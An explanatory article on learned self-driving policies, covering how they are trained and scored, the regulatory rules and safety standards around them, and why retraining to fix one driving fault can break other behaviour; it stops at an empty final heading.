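# Black-box driving policies: how they can be understood, controlled and corrected without breaking other behaviour

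## What is a learned driving policy, and when is it a black box?

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving system that determines where the car goes. It takes in sensor data, the car's own motion and a route, and outputs either a planned path for the next few seconds or direct steering and speed commands. Engineers used to write most of the policy by hand. In a learned policy, a neural network computes the output instead. The network is a very long calculation whose coefficients, called weights, come from training on examples of driving. The companies Tesla, Wayve and Waymo all run such networks on public roads.

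A policy is a black box when people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot read the reasons for a decision from the computation in between. It can be a black box even to its developers, who have every weight and can log every intermediate number. As Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) point out in their survey *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, a full description of a system's processing would be a complete and faithful explanation, but a person might still understand none of it.

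### One junction, two designs

Suppose a car has to turn left across oncoming traffic. The light is green, a van is coming the other way, and a pedestrian stands at the mouth of the side street.

A modular pipeline handles this in four steps. Perception turns the sensor data into a list of a van 45 metres away moving at 15 metres per second, a standing pedestrian and a green light. Prediction extends the list into the future and estimates that the van will reach the crossing point in three seconds. Planning compares possible paths using rules and penalties. The turn takes four seconds, so the planner picks a path in which the car rolls forward and waits. Control converts the path into brake pressure and a steering angle.

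If the car turns in front of the van anyway, an engineer can go through the records in order. Perception may have missed the van, or prediction may have had it turning off. The data passed between modules has names and units, so the engineer can usually find where the error began. The design also has drawbacks. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 270 papers, notes that each module has its own target, such as detection accuracy, while the planner needs safety and comfort, and that errors compound from one module to the next. Waymo's engineers, who worked this way for years, write in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that such "modular spaghetti" becomes unmaintainable at scale.

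A single network in the same car takes in camera images and outputs a path, for instance eight points covering the next four seconds. The layers in between produce numbers called activations. Some pattern in those numbers presumably represents the van, since the policy usually waits for vans, but nobody specified where that pattern is or what units it uses. If the car turns too early, the log contains the images, the bad path and many unlabelled activations. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes how developers lose the interfaces that let them test one module at a time, and how debugging becomes rounds of data selection and retraining "guided mainly by best guesses".

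### How the network learns

Most driving policies start with imitation learning, in which developers record human drivers and train a network to reproduce their actions. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network outputs an action for each recorded moment and a loss function measures how much it differs from the human's. The training procedure then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Developers don't have to define good driving, but a cloned policy that drifts a little off course reaches situations the human drivers never got into, and it has no examples of how to recover. It can also learn the wrong cue. Chen and colleagues give the example of a car waiting at a red light. In the recordings, the car is both stationary and braking for many frames, so the network may learn to brake because its speed is zero.

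In reinforcement learning, the policy learns by trial and error instead of from recorded driving. The policy drives, a reward function gives points for progress and deducts them for collisions, and training makes the well-rewarded actions more likely. Because early attempts include crashes, this training happens almost entirely in simulation. By 2024, Chen and colleagues had found no report of a driving network trained this way from scratch that could compete with imitation, probably because rewards give too weak a signal to train a deep vision network. Developers therefore tend to combine the two methods. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers trained their model on demonstrations and then refined it with reinforcement learning. Waymo also trains its driving model with rewards and penalties in a simulator.

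### "End-to-end" names a way of training

"End-to-end" describes a way of training a driving system, though people often use it as if it meant the same thing as "black box". *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, quotes Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo making this distinction: "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end." End-to-end training requires only that the error in the final driving decision flows back through every part of the system and adjusts it.

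*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Waymo's own design, which has three such parts. The first fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and their attributes. The second, a vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together), interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. The third, a decoder, uses the output of both to produce predictions, maps and the car's path. At the junction, an engineer could check whether the van was on the list of objects. But the decoder also receives embeddings, learned vectors that nobody can read this way, so the engineer could not tell from a correct list what the path depended on.

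Systems thus range from networks with nothing readable between the camera pixels and the planned path to jointly trained parts with several readable outputs. A company's label for its system is a poor guide to where it falls in this range. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company once used explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but dropped them because human values were hard to write as code. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's diagram of its supposedly monolithic network, and suggests that the monolithic and modular camps may both exaggerate their differences.

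### From steering angles to scored paths

Learned driving policies go back to the late 1980s and ALVINN, a network with 30 hidden units that steered a vehicle using a coarse camera image and a range finder. Their modern form dates from 2016, when Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA published *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They trained a network of about 250,000 weights on some 72 hours of human driving, with the steering angle as the only training signal. The network steered the car about 98% of the time on a typical drive in New Jersey. That figure excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another, and the network could not make a left turn at a junction.

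Bojarski and colleagues meant the last layers to act as a controller, but they write in that paper that joint training leaves no clean break between the parts that extract features and the parts that steer. They present this as an advantage, so giving up readability was part of the proposal from the start. They argue that engineers choose intermediate goals such as lane detection partly because people find them easy to interpret, and that there is no guarantee a system built around such goals drives best.

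A network that outputs a single path can go wrong at forks. If some of the human drivers it learned from went left and others right, the path with the smallest average error runs between the two roads. Trajectory scoring avoids this problem. The system takes many candidate paths from a fixed list or generates them for each scene, a network scores each one, and the car follows the best. The method had fallen out of fashion until 2024, when a scoring model called Hydra-MDP won a 143-team competition described in *NAVSIM* (2024). Hydra-MDP separately estimates several qualities of each candidate, including collision risk. An engineer can therefore see that the early turn won because its estimated collision risk was low, but not why the network gave it a low estimate.

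The runner-up in that competition used a vision-language model, and such models have since been developed into vision-language-action models, which produce text as well as a path. Alpamayo-R1 takes in images from several cameras and the car's recent motion, writes a short chain of reasons linking causes in the scene to the decision they call for, and then generates a path of 64 points. Its successor, which NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026) documents, came out in August 2026 with 34 billion weights. It is not settled how large a policy needs to be. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), released that November, presents a camera-only policy with 68 million weights. This policy trains in under a day on a single machine with eight graphics processors and, according to its developers, drives better in simulation than NVIDIA's earlier Alpamayo models.

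### Three properties that come apart

People who complain about black-box driving policies tend to mix up three properties. A policy is interpretable if people can tell why it acted as it did, controllable if they can make it act differently, and correctable if they can remove one fault without changing the rest of its behaviour.

For the first, Zablocki and colleagues borrow a useful test from legal scholarship on AI. An explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what were the main factors, would changing a certain factor have changed the decision, and why did two similar cases come out differently? For the early left turn, the questions are whether the van affected the decision at all, whether the car would have waited if the van had been closer, and why the car did wait at the same junction yesterday. An answer must also have fidelity, meaning that it describes the process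 that actually produced the decision, because a plausible explanation made up afterwards can mislead an engineer even if it satisfies a passenger.

A policy can be easy to control even if nobody understands how it works. Many policies take target points as input, which are positions on the intended route some tens of metres ahead. Learning to follow these points is easier than learning to interpret the camera image, and KE:SAI reports that such policies steer towards a target point even when it lies off the road. Moving the point therefore changes where the car goes, but it doesn't show how the network interprets the scene.

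Understanding a fault in a learned policy is also not enough to fix it. Researchers have known for nearly two decades that cloned policies tend to copy their own past motion, and so brake too late when the car in front slows down, but there is no line of code they can delete to stop this. KE:SAI addressed the fault by reorganising the whole training process. The network first learns perception, then planning with its own speed as an input. It receives three target points only in the final stage, and the developers randomly withhold 91% of these points, so about three quarters of the examples contain none. This fixes the fault but produces a new policy, which may differ from the old one in other ways. Changing hand-written code can also have unwanted effects. An engineer can find the rule for gaps in traffic and raise the required gap from four seconds to five, but the car may then never get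 across a busy junction.

Engineers can also stop a fault without understanding it. Waymo runs a validation layer, a separate component that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law. A check that rejects any turn with too small a gap would prevent the early left turn, even if the network stayed unchanged and nobody learned why it proposed the turn.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

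Researchers test driving policies in two ways to find out whether a correction has worked and what else it changed. In an open-loop test, they give the policy recorded situations and judge the plan it makes for each. The plans are never carried out, so the policy doesn't have to deal with their consequences. Traditionally, testers measure the distance between the planned path and the one the human drove. This method takes few resources and uses real sensor data, but it marks down good alternatives. If a driver could merge now or a moment later, only the choice in the recording counts as right.

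In a closed-loop test, the policy drives the car, and each decision affects the situation it faces next. Bojarski and colleagues built an early version in 2016. Their simulator shifted each frame of recorded video to match where the network's steering would have put the car, and counted an intervention whenever the car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre. They deducted six seconds for each intervention, so ten interventions in 600 seconds meant 90% autonomy. Current simulators add other road users who react to the car. In NVIDIA's example of a lane change, the car in the next lane continues along its recorded path in a replay, but may brake in a reactive simulation. Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark, has 220 routes covering 44 kinds of interaction, and a run succeeds only if the car arrives in time without a traffic violation.

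Much of the research on opaque policies reports results on NAVSIM, which sits between the two. The policy sees one real moment and commits to a four-second plan. A simulated car then follows the plan while everyone else moves as in the recording. The score for each scene, the PDMS (Predictive Driver Model Score), is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

All five terms lie between 0 and 1. NC stands for "no at-fault collision" and is 0 if the car hits a road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. DAC, drivable area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the road. These two multiply everything else, so a 0 in either makes the score for the whole scene 0. EP is progress along the route, relative to what a rule-based planner with perfect information could safely achieve. TTC, time-to-collision, is 0 if at any moment the car would hit something too soon if it continued straight at its current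 speed. C is comfort.

In the left-turn example, the policy might turn ahead of the van, touch nothing, stay on the road, drive smoothly and make 80% of the possible progress, but at one point come too close. Then NC, DAC and C are 1, EP is 0.8 and TTC is 0, so the score is (4 + 0 + 2) / 12 = 0.5. With a safe margin, it would be 11/12, or 0.92. If the car had cut the corner over the pavement, the score would be 0. A red light would not have changed the score, because PDMS ignores traffic lights. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes an extended version, EPDMS, which adds traffic lights and driving direction as multipliers and includes lane keeping and a second comfort measure in the average.

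PDMS is usually given as a percentage. On the standard test set, a car that holds its speed and direction scores 20.6, and a small network that receives the car's own motion and the driving command, but no images, scores 65.6. TransFuser, a well-known end-to-end policy, scores 84.0, and human drivers score 94.8. The best version of DrivoR, the policy in *Driving on Registers* (2026), scores 94.6. Matching people on this test is a much weaker result than matching them at driving, because the test only scores four-second plans among traffic that never reacts. *NAVSIM* reports that PDMS tracks closed-loop results better than distance from the human path does, but warns that a high PDMS does not guarantee good closed-loop results.

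*S2Planner* (2026) cautions against applying the formula to columns in published tables that are already averaged over the test set. For TransFuser, doing so gives 80.1, almost four points below its true score, probably because different failures often occur in the same scene. A scene with a collision usually has a bad time-to-collision too, but it scores zero only once, while the averaged columns count the same failure twice.

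## Why is an opaque policy a problem in safety-critical use?

A driving policy can do well on every available test even if its developers cannot explain any of its decisions. How much this matters depends on what people need the explanation for. Engineers need it to find the cause of a failure, to argue before release that the car is safe, and to predict where it will fail next. Courts and insurers need it to decide who is responsible for a crash. Testing a policy without reading its internal state helps with all four tasks, but much more with some than others.

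### Finding the cause of a failure

If a car turns left in front of an oncoming van, the policy may have failed to detect the van, estimated its speed wrongly, or got both right and turned anyway. Each fault needs a different fix, and engineers who can't tell which fault occurred have to guess which fix to make.

The engineers can still replay the recording in a simulator, move the van closer, slow it down or remove it, and see when the car waits. If the car turns at the same moment whatever the van does, the van probably had no influence on the decision. This doesn't show what went wrong inside the network, though, and the result holds only for the variations they tried.

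Engineers often try to correct a driving policy by sorting test results by type of situation, adding examples of the types that go badly to the training data and retraining. Zablocki and colleagues warn that this cycle may stop making progress on some kinds of mistake, and that engineers then have to look at the network's inner workings. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that different training runs on the same data may give different results. This makes it harder to tell whether a fault disappeared after retraining because of the new examples or because of variation between runs.

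### Arguing before release that the car is safe

An engineer can specify what a brake has to do, such as stop the car from a given speed within a given distance, and then test it. Nobody has an equally exact requirement for a driving policy, and nobody can list all the situations it will meet. If the planning code is hand-written, part of the safety argument can rely on the design, because an engineer can point to the rule that rejects any gap in traffic shorter than four seconds. An opaque policy contains no such rule, so the argument has to rely on samples of its behaviour.

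The strength of that argument depends on the samples. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), by the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body with 69 member countries, finds that scenario tests can give assurance about common situations but have more trouble with rare ones because data on them is scarce. Manufacturers may also tune their cars to scenarios they know in advance. The ITF therefore wants authorities to keep updating and randomising the scenarios.

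### Predicting the next failure

Suppose the van was white and the light was fading. Engineers will want to know whether the policy has a problem with white vehicles, with dusk or with that particular junction. Knowing the cause would tell them where to look for similar failures. Without it, they have to search through large amounts of driving. Waymo, for example, uses an AI "critic" to look for poor driving in the millions of miles its cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles.

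A search like this can only find failures that the simulator produces or the fleet encounters, and that the critic recognises as failures. Waymo's cars still drove through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Human drivers often meet both situations. These cases aren't evidence that opacity caused the failures, since Waymo's system has several readable outputs, but they suggest that a very large amount of testing from the outside can leave ordinary situations unsolved.

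### Answering for a crash

*Explainability and Standards for Connected, Cooperative, Automated Mobility (CCAM)* (Balcombe, 2023) uses the case of Molly, a girl hit by a car while crossing the road alone. If the car was driving itself, investigators depend heavily on what it recorded. A good log records what the sensors picked up, which path the policy planned and when the car braked. Investigators who have the same software can also rerun the last few seconds before the crash and vary them, as engineers do.

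That may be enough to establish that the car broke a traffic rule, but it is harder to establish whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the failure. Zablocki and colleagues note that a court might want a detailed account of every aspect of the decision, or disclosure of source code, training data and performance analyses. In a lawsuit, a manufacturer also has an interest in giving after-the-fact explanations that are persuasive rather than faithful.

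### What failure-free miles can prove

The main alternative to understanding a policy is to count how often it fails. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, calculated how much driving this would take. It used the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. The failure rate per mile, F, is therefore 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and the chance of completing one mile without a death is R = 1 − F.

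If every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ. A car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver could therefore have a clean record by luck, but this becomes less likely as the distance grows. To claim with confidence C that the car is at least as safe as that driver, testers need a distance at which luck would produce a clean record with a probability of only 1 − C:

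Rⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3.00 and ln(R) is about −1.09 × 10⁻⁸, so the required distance is 275 million miles. Human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles by the same reasoning.

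Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If its true fatality rate were 20% lower, testers would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing the difference at 95% confidence.

Critics have disputed details of these calculations. Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, argues that Kalra and Paddock should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Its figure of 67 million miles for 50% confidence corresponds to about 290 million at 95%, slightly more than their 275 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering society SAE, criticises RAND and others for using a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula above. The 11 billion figure uses a Gaussian approximation,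 but a test of that length would include about 100 deaths, enough for the approximation to work well.

The choice of benchmark matters more. Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. If nobody had died in the first 200 million, the formula would give 89% confidence that its cars were no more dangerous than the average US driver. But that average includes motorcycles, rural roads and old cars, while Waymo chooses where it operates. The ITF recommends comparing like with like and checking whether risk has shifted from some groups of people to others, which a single average would hide.

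### How much of the evidence survives an update

The formula assumes that R stays the same for the whole distance. A retrained policy has its own failure rate, so strictly speaking, miles driven by earlier versions of the software don't count towards its total.

Large fleets make this less impractical than it was in 2016. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's distances and how long a fleet covering five million miles a week would take to drive each.

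| Claim to show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (55 weeks) | 3.9 million miles (5 to 6 days) | 1.6 million miles (2 days) |
| 20% better than human drivers (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles (over 40 years) | 161 million miles (32 weeks) | 65 million miles (13 weeks) |

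The short times in the first row are optimistic. A car only as safe as a human driver would have a 5% chance of covering the distance without a failure, so in practice only a much safer car would pass. Still, a fleet this size would quickly reveal whether an update had made minor crashes much more common.

Monitoring the fleet would not quickly reveal an update that made a rare and deadly mistake possible. Suppose a new version causes one extra death per 100 million miles, enough to roughly double the human rate. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week would have about a 5% chance of seeing even one of those extra deaths in the first week. If the developer releases another version a month later, the fleet will probably have produced no evidence of the problem by then.

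Developers can keep some of the earlier evidence if they can show that the new version behaves like the old one in most situations. If they change a hand-written rule about left turns, they can trace which other decisions depend on it and argue that motorway driving hasn't changed. Retraining may alter any of a network's weights, so they have to compare the two versions on recorded and simulated situations instead. This comparison can cover far more miles than a road test, but it gives little evidence about situations missing from the collection, where an unknown fault is most likely.

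### What standards and regulators require

ISO 26262, the older standard for vehicle electronics and software, mainly covers malfunctions. A policy that turns in front of a van may have no malfunction in this sense, because every chip works and the software runs the network without error. ISO 21448 (2022) covers such cases. Developers who follow it look for situations in which a system is dangerous even though it works as designed, and try to reduce both the known and the unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components, including their training data. UL 4600 (2020) sets out what should go into an autonomous vehicle's safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. All of these standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them, and none requires a developer to explain a car's individual decisions.

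The United Nations takes a similar approach in the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which its vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and a parallel technical regulation for countries such as the United States that follow a different system. Both require manufacturers to demonstrate that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers do this with a safety case and a safety management system rather than by passing a fixed set of tests. They must also have the management system audited, monitor their cars after release and equip them to record safety-relevant data (UN News, 2026).

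The *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, summarises guidance under which manufacturers must explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do, but may choose among several methods. So a manufacturer has to justify its method of assessment, but doesn't have to show why the policy made a particular turn. The recorder helps investigators establish what happened, but its data doesn't show why the policy acted as it did.

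At an earlier meeting, also documented by GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles took the view that a new version of AI software relevant to a vehicle's approval must itself be approved before deployment. This makes the authority review each such version, but the review doesn't provide the missing miles of driving.

It isn't clear how soon the new rules will matter. An AI-generated summary on the Straits Times page gives January 2027 as their starting date, while Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the regulation would enter into force about a month after the vote. Countries that signed up to the parallel technical regulation must also write it into their own law, though NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, explains that they may adopt all or part of it, or report in writing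 why they cannot. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's government is building on it by drafting mandatory standards with more detailed technical requirements.

US federal policy requires less. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles without advance approval from the authorities. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would have accepted reporting and disclosure requirements in return for possible exemptions from vehicle standards. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the agency expected few companies to take part because industry groups had said the burden outweighed the benefit. An existing order on crash reporting remains in a streamlined form.

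NHTSA now wants to define "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles and tests to measure them. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg, in an article that Claims Journal republished, that the standards should let a manufacturer "know with certainty" whether a vehicle meets them. This differs from the UN approach and brings back the problem of tuning to known tests. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill that reached the House of Representatives in February 2026, would make manufacturers write a safety case. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, they would have to show it to the government on request but would not need approval. A safety case is a weak substitute for understanding the policy if no outsider reads it, and the draft would not make companies submit theirs routinely. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer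 group, objected to the draft for that omission at a hearing that Smart Cities Dive covered.

The ITF comes closest to demanding explanations of individual decisions, recommending that developers design AI systems to explain how specific inputs lead to specific decisions so that known risks don't recur. But the ITF is a think tank, and its recommendations aren't binding. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. However, Zablocki and colleagues find that the issues this law raises in driving generally concern personal data in recordings, such as faces and number plates.

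### Is measured safety enough?

Waymo argued in an August 2026 post that "you can't build trust with a black box", because a network that turns raw pixels directly into steering commands can fail in ways that are hard to understand. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, is quoted in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* as saying that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi among the companies taking the end-to-end approach, and notes that the standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo because of its long head start.

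Waymo's post gives no figures for the systems that fell short, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. Its remedy is a validation layer that is itself based on AI, which does not make the driving model easier to understand, so the post is an argument for independent checks more than for explanations. Waymo supports its lessons with its safety data, as its opponents would.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, took the opposing view in a 2018 interview with *Wired*, arguing that regulators should judge neural networks by how they perform. People can't explain most of what they do either, he said, and they make up a story if someone insists on an explanation. The UN rules are broadly consistent with this view, since their benchmark is a human driver, and examiners don't inspect drivers' brains. Insisting on explanations could also lead to more deaths. Kalra and Paddock point out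 that failing to recognise that a car is safer than human drivers would delay a useful technology and prolong the dangers of human driving.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. A short driving test works because examiners know a great deal about human beings in general. They can assume that a learner who stops for a child in a red coat will also stop for one in a yellow coat, but they have no such knowledge about a new network. The ITF similarly says that AI systems reach decisions in a fundamentally different way from people, so rules written for human drivers don't fit them. A fault in a shared policy is also present in the whole fleet at once, whereas one person's bad habit affects one car. And a software update can change how a policy drives overnight, which doesn't happen with a human driver.

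Hinton's argument about explanations is stronger. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of one left turn doesn't show how often the car gets left turns wrong, which only measurement can establish. If a policy stayed the same for long enough, its record could show that it was safer than human drivers even if nobody understood it. But developers keep changing their policies, often to fix a fault. After they correct left turns, they can't tell from the fleet's past record whether the car still stops for school buses.

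## Why can correcting one behaviour damage others?

A driving network uses the same weights at junctions, on motorways and behind school buses. It has no separate part for left turns that engineers could repair on its own, so training that changes the weights for one situation changes them for all situations.

### What one training step does elsewhere

The loss measures the policy's error on a training example. Its gradient has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. A training step lowers the loss on that example by moving all the weights a small distance against the gradient.

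Suppose engineers train on case i, the early left turn, and case j is stopping for a school bus. Let gᵢ and gⱼ be the gradients for the two cases and η the step size. For a small step, the loss on case j changes by approximately

ΔLⱼ ≈ −η (gᵢ · gⱼ)

The dot product gᵢ · gⱼ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If it is positive, the gradients point in broadly the same direction, and the step on the left turn also makes the policy better at stopping for the bus. If it is negative, the step makes the policy worse at stopping for the bus. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, call the first effect transfer and the second interference. The table shows both effects in an invented network with three weights, using a step size of 0.01.

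| Case | Gradient | Dot product with the left-turn gradient | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn in front of a van (the training example) | (2, −1, 0) | 5 | −0.05 |
| Turn across a cycle lane | (1, −1, 3) | 3 | −0.03 |
| Motorway driving | (1, 2, 5) | 0 | 0 |
| Stopping for a school bus | (−3, 1, 4) | −7 | +0.07 |

Here the step harms the school bus case more than it improves the left turn. Motorway driving depends on the same weights, but the effects of the changes on it cancel out.

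Giving each situation its own weights would prevent interference, but Riemer and colleagues point out that it would also prevent transfer. The policy would then have to learn about vans and buses separately.

The original training mixes all kinds of driving. A training step on a left turn may raise the loss on school buses, but a later step on a school bus lowers it again, so the final weights are a compromise between the two. If engineers then train only on left turns, the loss on school buses can rise with no later step to lower it.

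A higher loss doesn't always change what the car does. If a trajectory-scoring policy gives waiting 0.90 and turning 0.40, the car will still wait after a shift of 0.03. The same shift can make it turn if the scores are 0.62 and 0.60. An update may therefore leave the car's behaviour the same in most situations and change it completely in a few.

A correction can damage behaviour in situations unlike the one engineers were trying to fix. *Distal Interference* (2024) describes how training on one input can change a network's output for a distant one, and finds the problem worst when the network's internal representations of the two overlap heavily. Engineers can counter this by storing gradients from old cases and removing the part of each new training update that lies along them. According to *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026), this cancels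 the update's first-order effect, but only on cases whose gradients the stored ones cover. A correction could therefore still change how the policy responds to a school bus if the stored gradients don't cover that case.

### When the policy has learned the wrong cue

A correction can also fail to fix the fault it was meant for. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a policy that learns from images showing both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can reproduce the driver's braking by relying on the light and ignoring a pedestrian in the road. It does well on recordings but fails when driving, because the light stays off until the policy itself brakes. The policy has learned a cue that accompanies the right action without causing it, which is called causal confusion.

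The same paper reproduces results from an earlier driving experiment in the video game GTA V. Two policies were identical except that one also received the car's past positions. That policy did better on demonstrations held back from training, but when the two policies drove, it covered about half the distance and had roughly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, with a wide spread). An open-loop test, such as the one on held-back demonstrations, can therefore favour the policy with the wrong cue.

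Suppose the brake-light policy fails to stop for a pedestrian at a crossing, and its developers add 1,000 recordings of drivers who do stop. The light comes on in all of these recordings too, so it still predicts braking perfectly. Even if the policy learns to brake at crossings, which fixes the reported failure, it may still depend on the light to brake for a cyclist or a fallen branch.

Hiding the dashboard would solve the problem, because the light tells the policy nothing useful. The car's own speed is harder to do without, because a policy needs it to judge whether it can complete a turn. But speed also allows the shortcut from the red-light example, in which the policy brakes because the car is already stationary. *CausalVAD* (2026) reports that the planning error of an existing driving model rises steeply without its speed input, and takes this as a sign of a shortcut. The test shows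 that the model depends heavily on speed, but it doesn't distinguish legitimate use from the shortcut.

De Haan and colleagues propose training one policy that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finding out which subset works by letting the policy drive or by asking an expert. The method needs a simulator or a patient expert, since recordings alone can't show this. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some researchers blame feedback between a policy and its surroundings rather than causal confusion. It finds that each known case, whatever the problem is called, has needed its own fix or laborious repeated questioning of an expert, and that nobody has shown any of these fixes to transfer to another case. Language models may not help either, as *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) considers it unclear whether they improve driving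 through causal reasoning or through new shortcuts in the text.

### When parts have adapted to each other's errors

Systems with several learned parts have a further problem, which *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) sums up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one of a model's inputs has always been slightly wrong, the model has probably learned to compensate, so correcting the input makes the model's output wrong.

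Suppose a car's perception system reports every distance 10% too short, and its planner has learned to correct for this. The car needs to turn across the path of a van that is 56 metres away and approaching at 15 metres per second. The van will arrive in 3.7 seconds, and the turn takes 4. Perception reports about 50 metres, the planner corrects this to 56, and the car waits. Engineers then fix the perception system so that it reports 56 metres, but the planner still corrects for the old error and treats this as 62. At that distance the van would take 4.1 seconds to arrive, so the car turns in front of it.

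If the parts exchange latent vectors instead of measurements in metres, even an equally good replacement can cause a failure. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a perception network twice, changing only its random starting values, then connected the second version to a driving policy that had learned with the first. On simulated right turns into dense traffic, the driving score fell from 98.58 to 34.91. The two networks recognised the scene about equally well but encoded it differently. A simple linear conversion between the encodings, fitted to 2,048 pairs of samples, brought the score back to 96.00. Engineers can therefore repair this kind of mismatch with little data, although a test on one type of junction doesn't show whether the car's other behaviour also recovered.

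Improving one part of a driving system can make later parts worse, even after they are retrained. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, improved a network that estimates depth from two cameras, then retrained the detectors that use its output. The average precision of one car detector fell from 39.9 to 38.8, and that of a pedestrian detector of the same design fell from 34.4 to 27.6.

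Car detection probably got worse because the new depth network, though more accurate at close range, was less accurate far away, where most of the cars were. The drop for pedestrians is more surprising, because the test covered only people within 20 metres, where depth estimates had improved. But the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new depth network raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2.

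### Negative flips

All these mechanisms can produce a version that is better on average but fails on some cases the old one got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call each such failure a negative flip. They compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. If each was right on half of those images, replacing one with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of the test images without changing overall accuracy.

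Suppose a driving policy passes 9,800 of 10,000 test scenarios. A fix repairs 60 of the 200 failures but breaks 49 (0.5%) of the scenarios that passed. The new version passes 9,800 + 60 − 49 = 9,811, so the pass rate rises from 98.00% to 98.11%. The pass rate alone doesn't show that the car now fails in 49 scenarios it used to handle.

Even the overall improvement may be due to chance. The update repaired 60 scenarios and broke 49. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two versions on the same cases, uses only these 109 scenarios, because their results changed. If the update were equally likely to repair a scenario or break one, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three.

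The better a policy is, the less damage a fix can do before the damage cancels the benefit. In the example, the fix raises the pass rate as long as it breaks fewer than 0.61% of the passes. If the policy already passed 9,990 of 10,000 scenarios, a fix that repaired all ten failures but broke 0.1% of the passes would gain nothing.

Driving planners can have many more flips than this. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, further trained a planner called PlanTF on one type of situation at a time. On average, an update changed the result in 26–29% of the test scenarios of other types, while the overall pass rate on them fell by at most six percentage points. Some of these changes are due to chance, since two training runs that differed only in their random seed disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios.

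Developers can reduce negative flips through training. Yan and colleagues first gave extra weight to the images that the old classifier got right, which reduced the flip rate only from 6.4% to 5.7%. Penalising the new classifier for departing from the old one's outputs, especially on those images, reduced it to 2.4% and left the error rate almost unchanged.

### What a release team must check

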